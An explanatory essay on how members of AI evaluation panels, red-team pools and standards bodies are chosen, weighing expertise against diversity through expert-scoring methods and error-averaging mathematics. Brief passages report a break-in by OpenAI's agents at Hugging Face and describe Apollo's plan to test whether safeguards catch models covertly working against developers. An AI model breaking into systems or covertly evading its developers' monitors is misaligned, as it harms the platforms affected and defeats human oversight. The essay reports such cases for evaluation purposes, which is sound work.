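# Choosing the members of AI evaluation panels, red-team pools and standards bodies: diversity and expertise

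## What evaluation panels, red-team pools and standards bodies decide

Companies and governments rely on groups of people to judge artificial intelligence systems. Some of these people read a chatbot's answers and mark them safe or unsafe. Others try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault, and others sit on committees that write the technical requirements for AI products. People who care about AI safety disagree about whether to choose members for their skill at the task, for a mix of backgrounds and viewpoints, or for their stake in the outcome. The members' judgements affect products that hundreds of millions of people use and, in Europe, how the law is applied.

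### The three bodies

An evaluation panel is a group of people who judge AI outputs or whole AI systems. Its members may be paid raters who score or label one output at a time, specialists, or an appointed advisory body. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a panel of specialists that OpenAI assembled to advise on ChatGPT's conversations with users in mental distress. OpenAI drew on its network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them took part. They wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, rated the safety of replies from different models and commented on the company's approach. The psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI picked the members and decided how to use their work. With the network's help, it built tests that it now runs on new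 models before release.

A red-team pool is the group of people recruited to search an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour, before or after release. In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Shaw, Anthis and colleagues (2024) trace the practice to American military exercises of the Cold War and then to computer security. They say the people who now do it for AI include contracted experts, permanent employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users. For example, Anthropic has hired crowd workers to try to get its models to produce harmful content.

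At the other end of the scale of access, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four research organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, inside the company. OpenAI calls them embedded assessors, but its stated aim, to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", is a red team's aim. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, then check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI chose the four organisations and in many cases approves each member of their teams. Public reports are to follow, though Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

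A standards body is an organisation whose committees write technical standards by agreement among their members. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, run a joint committee on AI called JTC 21, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat. National standards bodies nominate most of the people who draft the standards. CEN-CENELEC says the committee's tasks are to adopt suitable international standards and to write European ones at the European Commission's request. Some of these are meant to become harmonised standards. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the relevant law, here the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't follow it must show by other means that it complies. JTC 21's members therefore have a kind of power that OpenAI's clinicians lack, since OpenAI can set aside a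 clinician's advice without legal consequences.

### Facts, harms and rules

Members of evaluation panels, red-team pools and standards bodies answer three kinds of question, and much of the argument over who should serve on them comes from failing to distinguish these kinds.

If a model writes attack software, whether the software works has a ground truth, meaning an answer that is correct regardless of who is asked, and a tester can find it by running the code on an isolated machine. Often nobody can run such a test. If a chatbot describes how to make a virus more transmissible, no one will grow the virus to grade the answer, so the developer asks virologists and uses their opinion instead. Machine learning researchers often call this kind of opinion "ground truth" too. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024), a review of 112 papers that mention experts or non-experts, describes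 a project in which experts labelled the breathing patterns of patients on ventilators and the researchers used those labels as "ground truth" for testing an algorithm. Whether a patient was out of step with the ventilator is a matter of fact, and the experts' labels could be wrong about it.

Evaluative questions are about how bad an output is, and for whom. Two raters may agree on what a joke about a religious minority means and who is likely to read it, yet rate it differently on a scale from harmless to hateful, without either being wrong about a fact. Some ratings are still better than others, since a rater who misses the slang in the joke has misread it. But some disagreement may remain after misreadings are corrected, and no laboratory can remove it. Most of the ratings in large safety datasets are evaluative judgments of this kind.

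Rule-making means deciding what developers should have to do, for example whether they must log every failure, show a crisis hotline or let outsiders read the source code. These decisions require facts, a view of how bad the failures are, and a judgment about who should bear the burden of preventing them. Industry and its critics usually disagree about who should bear that burden.

OpenAI's clinicians dealt with all three. Judging whether a user's messages show signs of mania is largely a clinical matter, and a psychiatrist knows more about it than a lay person. Judging whether a given reply was desirable is evaluative. By writing ideal replies, the clinicians also helped to set what are in effect rules for how a product should speak to people. The mixture is clearest in what OpenAI calls emotional reliance. Its written guide distinguishes healthy use of a chatbot from exclusive attachment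 at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. A psychologist can say what tends to happen to people who withdraw from their friends, but a priest, a civil libertarian and the lonely adult concerned might also have views on whether a company should steer that adult back towards friends, as one of OpenAI's model replies does.

Red-team pools and standards bodies also make value judgments as well as technical ones. Apollo's staff can establish whether a safeguard caught a misbehaving model, but someone first has to decide which misbehaviour to look for. A red-teamer often makes that decision without noticing, by choosing what to try first. METR has also moved into rule-making. In October 2026, Mother Jones reported, it proposed that outside evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. On a standards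 committee like JTC 21, an engineer can say whether an accuracy test gives the same result twice, but how many errors a hospital or a job applicant should have to tolerate is a value judgment. CEN-CENELEC recognises this, since its committee is supposed to serve market and societal needs and to underpin the EU's "principles, and values".

Developers have been more willing to ask outside experts factual questions than to share other decisions with them. In the papers Díaz and Smith reviewed, experts mostly supplied labels or explained how an established process works. Díaz and Smith found only four cases where experts helped decide what a system should predict and how people should use it. Their search was limited to papers with words such as "domain expert" in the title, so the review covers only part of the field.

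### Diverse in what, expert in what

"Diversity" has at least four meanings in this debate. Demographic diversity is the spread of members across age, gender, ethnicity, country and similar traits. Geographic diversity is the part of demographic diversity that concerns place, and people tend to track it separately on international bodies, where governments count seats. Cognitive diversity means differences in the information, methods and assumptions that members bring to a problem. A demographically diverse group may or may not have it. Thirty doctors from thirty countries, for example, may all have learned from the same textbooks. Interest balance is the spread of members across the parties with a stake in the result, such as firms, workers, consumers and public authorities.

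Organisations often claim one kind of diversity and let readers assume the others. OpenAI's statement that its clinicians "represent global views" refers to geography; all of them are health professionals. The company also promised an assessment system with "diverse expertise and approaches", as quoted by ITPro, by which it meant something close to cognitive diversity. The four assessors do work differently. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, while Apollo concentrates on covert misbehaviour. But their interests are much alike, because all four are research labs that evaluate AI models and none of them speaks for users or workers. JTC 21's Task Group on Inclusiveness aims instead for a balance of interests. It tries to bring new stakeholders into the discussions and publishes a newsletter with the help of the European Trade Union Confederation.

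Expertise also comes in three kinds. Technical expertise is knowledge of how AI systems work and how to test or break them. Domain expertise is trained knowledge of the subject in which people use the system, such as psychiatry, virology or employment law. Lived experience is what a person knows from being affected, for example by having an illness, doing a job or being the target of an insult.

People who select members rely heavily on formal credentials. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, used contributors with at least three years of practical experience, who had to pass an examination in their field and then a trial round of the actual work. This is a fairly strict expertise threshold, a minimum qualification that every member must meet before any other criterion applies. A panel with a strict threshold can still draw most of its members from one country's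 elite. About 61 per cent of the *Xpertbench* contributors came from leading Chinese universities and research institutions, and more than two hundred others came from institutions abroad.

Other projects define expertise much more loosely. Of the 112 papers in the review by Díaz and Smith, 51 gave no explicit criterion for who counted as an expert or a non-expert. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. When researchers named a criterion, it was usually education or professional standing. It was rarely lived experience, although the review cites earlier work that treated annotators as experts on that basis.

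Because "expertise" and "diversity" each have several meanings, two people can dispute the make-up of a panel and both be right. A defender of OpenAI's clinicians can call them expert and diverse because they have domain expertise and span 60 countries. A critic can reply that the panel is neither, because it included no patients who have been through a psychotic episode and because the company whose product was under review picked every member. The critic is thinking of the experience of being affected and the balance of interests. Adding psychiatrists from more countries would not address that complaint, and adding a patient would not satisfy someone who worries that the panel's members cannot tell mania from ordinary excitement.

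### Where legitimacy comes from

People want these bodies to be legitimate as well as accurate. A decision is legitimate when the people it binds have reason to accept it, including those who would have decided differently. Perceived legitimacy is whether they do accept it, and the two can differ. The public may accept a well-publicised sham review or distrust a scrupulous committee.

The reasons to accept a decision usually concern who took part, how the process ran and how good the result is. Scholars of the European Union call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. The dispute over OpenAI's embedded assessors involves all three. Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's say over who joins the teams. It had more complaints about the process. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property,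 and Transluce will see only what the company has approved in advance. On results, the magazine pointed to the summer, when three outside researchers investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. OpenAI has responded mainly on process. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings, as well as cool-off periods.

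Strengthening one source of a panel's authority may weaken another. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He argues that governments will act only on scientific assessments that take account of political realities, but that the assessments are credible only if scientists are free from political influence. A panel that fails to balance these two needs loses its authority. Reserving seats for every region involves governments, but it also gives them a reason to care who is chosen.

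### Four positions

In the 1920s, the American writers Walter Lippmann and John Dewey disagreed about how much to leave to experts. Lippmann, a journalist, thought modern society was too complicated for ordinary citizens to direct and wanted to leave most of that work to qualified insiders. Dewey, a philosopher, agreed that inquiry was a job for experts, but held that the public must be able to judge what the experts' findings meant for its common concerns. Dewey's division of labour roughly follows the line between factual and evaluative questions, and it depends on someone being able to draw that line.

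There are four positions on who should sit on these AI bodies. The first is that selectors should choose the people with the greatest relevant technical or domain skill, because the most important questions have right answers and unskilled members get them wrong. The second is that a mixed group judges more accurately than a uniform one, because people with different information and assumptions make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The third is that people affected by an AI system have a claim to a seat whether or not including them makes the group's judgments more accurate. The fourth, a compromise, is to set an expertise threshold and then balance country, gender, interest or other traits among those who pass it. The EU chose the Scientific Panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act in roughly this way.

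Some of the disagreements between these camps are about things that can be measured. One is how much of a panel's work has a ground truth. Another is whether its members' errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same cases. If they are, adding more people like them helps very little. It is also an empirical question whether demographic variety brings cognitive variety with it, or does so only sometimes, on some topics. Where a panel sets a threshold for membership, researchers can test whether it screens out bad judgement or mostly screens out people without degrees.

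The rest is a matter of values. Suppose nine out of ten raters find an output harmless and the tenth belongs to the group it insults. A majority vote, the most common aggregation rule (the method for combining individual judgements into one verdict), will record the output as safe. Whether that is correct or unjust depends on the purpose of the vote. People also differ over how much accuracy they would give up to involve more of those affected by a decision, and over who should set the standard. If a study found that a panel of specialists did just as well without patients, that would settle the matter for someone who sees the panel as a measuring instrument, but not for someone who thinks patients have a right to be on it.

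## The case for choosing members by technical expertise

Someone who treats a panel as a measuring instrument will want members who measure well. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of a diner whose heart stops in a restaurant, when it is sensible to ask for a doctor rather than take a straw poll. It also quotes Socrates, who thought that "a good decision is based on knowledge and not on numbers", although most of the paper defends averaging several opinions.

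Supporters of expert panels think much of AI evaluation depends on spotting faults that lay raters can't see. Suppose a model explains how to grow a dangerous virus, and one step in the explanation would kill the culture. A virologist may spot the step. A lay rater has to guess, and may raise the alarm over a recipe that fails or pass a working one because it looks mundane. Averaging the guesses of a hundred lay raters doesn't help if none of them can see the fault. Lay raters would have the same difficulty with a software patch that only appears to close a security hole. The European Commission made a similar argument about standards when critics complained that industry dominates JTC 21, saying that the work "requires highly technical profiles and industry expertise".

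There are also practical arguments for choosing specialists. A developer with a model waiting for release can probably convene six specialists sooner than it can recruit and brief a broad panel. Reviewers of biological answers have to read instructions that the developer wants to keep from spreading, and each extra reader could leak them. A physician who signs a careless assessment risks a licence and a reputation, while an anonymous worker paid by the label risks little. But speed and secrecy are reasons to keep a panel small and vetted whether or not its members are experts, since patients can sign a confidentiality agreement as easily as psychiatrists can.

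### Credentials, reputation and past results

The argument depends on being able to identify experts. Credentials, the usual starting point, are easy to check and distinguish trained people from untrained ones. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and a colleague asked teachers and students at a training institution technical questions. The teachers did significantly better, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022).

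Credentials and reputation are much less useful for choosing among people who all have some training. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The 123 participants came from medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science, ecology and conservation biology, and ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. They described their training and jobs to the group, in some workshops in about a minute each. Then they privately scored everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on factual questions in the field. A person's status was the average score their colleagues gave them. Everyone then answered five to ten questions whose answers the organisers had from unpublished experiments, regulatory databases and similar sources. In most workshops, participants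 discussed one another's estimates before answering again in private.

The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings at between 0.68 and 0.94, and colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But highly rated people were not reliably more accurate. The correlation between status and error ran from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, where a negative figure means that higher-status people were more accurate. None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. In every workshop but one, the group's average estimate after discussion was about as accurate as that of its best-regarded member, or more accurate.

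On this evidence, status may help a little in identifying accurate experts. Nine of the twelve correlations are in the expected direction, and in groups of 13 to 25 people only correlations of at least roughly 0.4 to 0.55 would have been statistically significant. But a selector who relies on status will often miss the most accurate people, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to find them is to test everyone. Cooke wrote more bluntly in the magazine *Resources* that good expert forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons".

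A track record is a better guide to expertise than reputation, provided it is long enough. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, an economist whom the *Wall Street Journal* named the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in the second half of 2005. For the first half of 2006, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Without a track record, people tend to judge expertise by cues such as how confident somebody sounds or how much they talk.

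### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's "classical model" judges experts by a test instead of by their reputation. Government agencies and researchers have used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. The usual alternative is to give every panel member's opinion equal weight.

The analyst first collects about ten "seed questions" from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the scale into four bins. If the expert judges her own uncertainty correctly, the truth should fall in these bins 5, 45, 45 and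 5 per cent of the time.

The analyst then calculates two scores. Calibration measures how closely the share of true answers in each bin matches the expected share. With *N* questions, *s* for the actual share in a bin and *p* for the expected share, the analyst adds up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bins and multiplies the sum by 2*N*. The analyst then uses a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom to convert the result into the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score, so a score near 1 is good and one near 0 is bad.

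Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst adds up *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) across the bins, where *r* is the share of the whole scale that each bin takes up, and then averages over the questions. An expert who says that a figure lies "between 0 and 100" may be perfectly calibrated but useless, and this measure gives her a low score.

An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the weighted panel on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the panel the best score.

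Three invented experts, A, B and C, each answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. All centre their ranges on 50, but A's ranges are 20 points wide, B's are 10 and C's are 4. The cut-off in this example is 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 84% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 16% |
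| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.58 | 0.005 | 0% |

C appears the most precise but is wrong the most often, with six of the ten true answers outside her ranges. Her narrow ranges give her slightly more than twice A's information score, but her calibration is about 400 times worse. Suppose the analyst asks all three how likely it is that a quantity exceeds a danger level, and they answer 30, 60 and 90 per cent. Equal weighting gives a combined estimate of 60 per cent, while performance weighting gives 35 per cent.

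### How well the scoring works

The early evidence for the method was weak. Cooke's team had judged the weighted panels with the same formula that set the weights, and on the same seed questions, which *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* rightly criticises. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) dealt with the reuse of questions by setting the weights on 80 per cent of each study's questions and scoring the panels on the rest, repeating this for different splits. Across 49 studies with 530 experts, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in five million tries. The score was still calibration times information, though, and on calibration alone the equally weighted panels did slightly better.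 The performance-weighted panels won because their ranges were narrower.

Cooke and colleagues also compared how close the forecasts came to the truth, which doesn't depend on that measure. A plain average of the experts' middle values had 1.65 times the error of the best performance-weighted forecast. Asking experts for ranges and combining them with equal weights removed most of that gap, and weighting by performance then cut the error by roughly another tenth. That gain is modest, and unlike the 49-study test, the forecast comparison didn't hold back any questions.

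The experts were also uneven, which matters more for choosing a panel. About three-quarters of the 530 would have failed a test of calibration at the usual 5 per cent level. To see whether the differences were due to chance, the same researchers randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In most studies they didn't, so some people are better at this than others.

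However, ten questions are not many for identifying those people. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, say that the score can detect only large differences between experts, although large differences are common. The weight given to each expert can also be unstable. Cooke's team tried different subsets of the 16 questions in a study of ice sheets with 20 experts. Eight experts received some weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total to all of it.

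Calibration scores are also less reliable when the questions are related. If all ten questions concern the same indicator in ten regions, one surprise can push every answer in the same direction and make a well-calibrated expert look incompetent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated this and found that up to 68 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts could fail on the standard score, when only 5 per cent should. In three social-science studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. Testing virologists with ten questions about one family of viruses would create the same problem.

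### A few good judges

Instead of working out a precise weight for each person, a selector can use test scores to rank people, then average the judgments of the top few equally. Mannes and colleagues compared this method with following the single best judge and with averaging everybody. They used 40 sets of laboratory data, in which nearly 1,400 people had estimated things like temperatures, distances and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. For each question, they ranked the judges only by earlier performance. The average of the top three to six consistently beat the top-ranked judge, and it matched or beat the average of the whole panel. The published version of their study, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), extended the analysis to 90 data sets and recommended five judges.

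The strategy works because it tolerates errors in the ranking. The top-ranked judge may have been lucky, like Sohn, but the top five are unlikely all to have been. Averaging their judgments lets one person's overestimate offset another's underestimate, and most of that benefit comes from the first three to five people. Leaving out the weakest judges also removes error that a full average would include. People tend to underestimate how much errors cancel. When the researchers described five forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and asked 96 adults how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 said 30, although the error would normally be smaller.

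Other researchers have found much the same with different methods. Budescu and Chen's *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* scored 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events by how much each improved the crowd's accuracy. Weighted forecasts from the people who improved it were more accurate than the unweighted crowd's. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri's *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* used fantasy football data to show that such groups can be picked in advance from past results. Even without selection, a large panel may do little better than a small one. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of natural resource management, the pooled estimates of all 58 participants were no better than those of the average group of five to nine.

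These results support using small expert panels, but only if the selector has a usable record of the judges' past performance. Without one, the selector may choose worse judges over better ones.

### Blind spots and missing records

Critics object that experts from one field or one employer tend to make the same mistakes. Until the 1960s doctors routinely removed children's tonsils, often needlessly, partly because each took the others' practice as evidence that the operation was right. Experts in the ice-sheet study also tended to err together. Nane and Cooke looked at where the true answer fell within each expert's range, and found that the choice of question accounted for 55 per cent of the variation and the choice of expert for less than 2 per cent. On two of the sixteen questions all 20 experts put their middle value too low, so no weighting of those values could have produced a correct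 answer. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that how far experts agree does not predict how well their panel performs.

Defenders of expertise can respond to the complaint about blind spots by proposing a wider choice of experts. A panel on biological risk could include a virologist, an aerosol engineer and someone who has run a public laboratory, from different institutions, and all would still know far more than a lay rater. I think this is a good answer, but it means the selector is no longer simply taking the people with the highest individual scores, because a fifth virologist can add less to the panel than a first engineer.

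The second objection is that almost none of this applies to AI evaluation as companies practise it, because most evaluators have no scored record. Díaz and Smith found that selectors usually go by education and professional standing, the cues that did poorly in the workshops.

Developers could start scoring reviewers, and entry tests like those of *Xpertbench* are a small step towards this. Security is the easiest field, since running the attack code shows which reviewers were right about whether it would work. In biology, organisers could use unpublished laboratory results. Experts may be more willing than one would expect: of the 124 who attended the Australian and New Zealand workshops, only one refused to let the organisers use his or her estimates. The main drawbacks, according to Cooke and colleagues, are the time it takes to find good questions and the shortage of analysts who can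 handle the statistics.

Burgman and colleagues leave writing the test to whoever needs accurate facts for the decision at hand. That is reasonable for a government assessing a plant disease, but less so for an AI company whose product the panel is judging, because the company could then pick the questions that decide whose opinion counts. A regulator or another outside body could write the questions instead.

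Scoring reviewers also requires questions with known answers. It can show who is good at predicting whether an exploit will run, but not which psychiatrist has the right view of how warmly a chatbot should speak to a lonely user, since psychiatrists disagree about such replies.

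## The case that mixed groups are more accurate

Testing candidates one at a time shows how often each is wrong, but not whether they make the same mistakes. Supporters of mixed groups claim that a panel may gain more from a less accurate member who makes different mistakes than from a more accurate one who repeats the others' mistakes.

Researchers have stated this claim mathematically for panels that average estimates, panels that vote, and groups whose members search for an answer together. Critics accept most of the algebra and mainly dispute what people choosing a panel can conclude from it.

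### Averaging estimates

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot mishandles a certain kind of message, and the true rate is 30 per cent. Three specialists with similar training estimate 24, 25 and 26 per cent. Their average is 25, five points too low, so its squared error is 25. Statisticians square errors so that misses above and below the truth don't cancel, and so that large misses count for more. A mixed panel estimates 18, 30 and 45 per cent. Two of its members miss by more than any of the specialists, but the panel's average is 31, so its squared error is only 1.

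The squared error of a group's average equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's average. Each member's error is the difference between her estimate and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives the variance plus the group's squared error. The cross-term drops out because the members' differences from the group's average add up to zero. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

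| Panel | Estimates | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar specialists | 24, 25, 26 | 25.7 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Mixed panel | 18, 30, 45 | 123 | 122 | 1 |
| Varied panel with a shared bias | 10, 20, 24 | 178.7 | 34.7 | 144 |

Since a variance is never negative, a panel's average never does worse than its members do on average, whether the panel is uniform or mixed. The panel in the last row might be a nurse, a lawyer and a teacher who tried the chatbot only in English and so missed its failures in other languages. They disagree with one another far more than the specialists do, but all their estimates are too low, by 12 points on average.

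The identity alone doesn't show whom to choose, because the variance and the members' errors depend on the same estimates, and a change of members can raise both. In the example, replacing the specialists with the mixed panel raises the variance by 121 and the members' average squared error by 97, so the group's error falls. Replacing them with the biased panel raises the variance by 34 and the average squared error by 153, so the group's error rises. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, has written that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error by as much as one more unit of average ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls this a mathematical mistake, because nobody can change the variance and hold the members' errors fixed. According to Romaniega, Page himself wrote in *The Diversity Bonus* that choosing the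 three people who differ most makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

The identity therefore holds whether or not diversity helps, as *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* also points out, and an analyst can calculate its terms only after learning the true answer.

### How far errors overlap

A selector needs a prediction, and for that she has to know how the members' errors relate to one another. Suppose *n* judges are unbiased, meaning that each one's errors average out to zero over many questions. Each judge's errors have variance *s*², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss together. The expected squared error of the judges' average is then

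*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The formula comes from adding up the judges' errors. The variance of the total is *n* × *s*² from the individual judges, plus *r* × *s*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average. As the panel grows, the part of the formula with *n* in it shrinks towards zero but *s*² × *r* stays, so adding more judges of the same kind never removes the error they share.

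Experts might have a typical error *s* of 10 points and errors that correlate at 0.6, perhaps because they trained in the same place and read the same journals. Members of a mixed group might be individually worse, with an *s* of 13, but have errors that correlate at only 0.1.

| Number of judges | Experts (*s* = 10, *r* = 0.6) | Mixed members (*s* = 13, *r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 169 |
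| 2 | 80 | 93 |
| 3 | 73 | 68 |
| 5 | 68 | 47 |
| No limit | 60 | 17 |

Experts are more accurate than a mixed panel when there are one or two judges, but the mixed panel is more accurate with three or more. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* reached a similar result in a model with several types of forecaster, where errors are more correlated within a type than between types. In small groups, most members should be of the most accurate type. In large groups, most should be of the type whose members' errors are least correlated with each other.

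With five judges, the mixed panel loses its advantage once its members' typical error passes about 15.6 points. It is still more accurate than the expert panel when its members' typical error is 50% larger than the experts', but when their error is twice as large, the mixed panel's squared error is 112, compared with 68 for the expert panel. A panel of lay raters may therefore be less accurate than experts on a hard biology question, however varied the raters are.

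A selector can also combine the two panels. Replacing one of the five experts with a member of the mixed panel, whose errors correlate at 0.1 with each expert's, lowers the squared error from 68 to about 56, even though the new member is less accurate than the expert who left. The same arithmetic supports putting an engineer on a panel of virologists. It also suggests that the small groups of top scorers that Mannes and colleagues recommend might improve if selectors considered how much the members' errors overlap as well as their scores.

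Experiments with people have also found this effect. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* reports three studies in which crowds that mixed intuitive and analytical judgements did better than crowds that used only one kind. In the two studies for which the paper reports error correlations, errors were less correlated between an intuitive and an analytical judge than between two judges of the same kind. In the third study, the mixed crowds beat the purely analytical ones even though the analytical judges were individually more accurate. The benefit grew with the size of the crowd and then levelled off, as the formula predicts.

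Companies choosing AI panels seldom know *r*. An organiser can estimate it only by putting questions with known answers to the same people, and most evaluators have no such record. Nane and Cooke found that the 20 ice-sheet experts tended to miss on the same questions, which suggests that overlap within one field can be large, but this gives no figure for psychiatrists judging chatbots. Without such figures, a selector has to guess whether a mixed panel's errors overlap less than those of specialists, and whether the difference is enough to make up for the specialists' greater skill.

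### Majority votes

Many raters mark a reply safe or unsafe instead of estimating a number, and the developer takes the majority's answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when to trust such a majority. In the simplest version of his jury theorem, every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is better than one half, and the voters err independently. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each rater is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 5 is right about 68 per cent of the time, in a group of 25 about 85 per cent and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

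The theorem also implies that adding raters makes a panel less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same panels are right about 32, 15 and 2 per cent of the time. Romaniega, criticising arguments for including everybody, stresses that unless somebody checks ability, a theorem of this kind can imply that the wrong answer is almost certain.

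Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote roughly as they limit the accuracy of an average. Suppose that on half of the questions all the raters follow the same cue, such as an ambiguous line in their instructions, and that this cue is right 60 per cent of the time. On the other half they judge independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. A panel of 101 is then right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the raters judged every question independently, and adding more raters cannot raise its accuracy above 80 per cent.

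Raters can also have good overall accuracy while most of them do worse than chance on one group of questions. Suppose each rater is right 80 per cent of the time on seven in ten chatbot replies, and 20 per cent of the time on the other three, because they contain insults in slang that few raters know. Each rater is right 62 per cent of the time overall, which seems high enough for Condorcet's theorem to apply. But a very large panel deciding by majority vote will be right on the first seven replies and wrong on the last three, so its accuracy stops at 70 per cent. Adding more raters of the same kind makes the panel more likely to be wrong on the replies with slang.

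Adding raters who know the slang helps only if the developer also changes how it assigns replies or uses the ratings. If two of nine raters know the slang, the other seven still outvote them. The developer has to give the two more weight, send replies involving slang to people who know it, or at least review replies on which a few raters disagree strongly with the rest. Averaging graded scores preserves some of the two raters' knowledge, which is lost in a majority vote.

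### Groups that search together

Red-teamers search for flaws rather than averaging estimates or voting, and one member may continue an attack where another got stuck. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that groups with varied tools can outperform groups of high-ability individuals at both prediction and problem solving. He says the gain in problem solving arises because tools can achieve more together than separately.

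He and the economist Lu Hong had already modeled it formally. Hong and Page (2004) claimed that a team drawn at random from a varied pool of intelligent problem solvers does better than a team of the best individuals. They based the claim on a computer simulation and a theorem, both set out in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

The simulation represents a problem as a ring of 2,000 points. Each point has a random height, and higher points stand for better answers. Each problem solver has a list of three different numbers. A solver with the list 4, 12, 5 checks the point four steps ahead and moves there if it is higher. Then it tries twelve steps, then five, and repeats the list until none of the three numbers leads to a higher point. In a group, the members take turns, each starting from the point where the previous one got stuck.

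In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 random landscapes, using numbers from 1 to 12, which allows 1,320 different solvers. Nine solvers picked at random reached an average height of 94.82, while the nine with the best individual scores reached 92.53. The gap is small, but the random group won on 97.6 per cent of the landscapes. The best solvers tend to have numbers in common, so they get stuck in the same places. On one landscape, all nine of them used both 4 and 12.

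Hong and Page's theorem concerns a more idealised version of the problem. Its assumptions, including some that they left unstated, are as follows.

- All solvers value the possible answers in the same way, one answer is the best, and no two answers have the same value.
- No solver ever replaces an answer with a worse one, and a solver gains nothing by working on its own result a second time.
- Every solver fails to reach the best answer from some starting points.
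- For every answer short of the best, at least one solver would move on from it. This is the "diversity" condition.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.
- Members of a group take turns until none of them would change the answer.
- The selector can draw any number of identical copies of each solver.

The conclusion is that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which randomly drawn solvers do better together than the same number of top individual performers from a second, larger draw.

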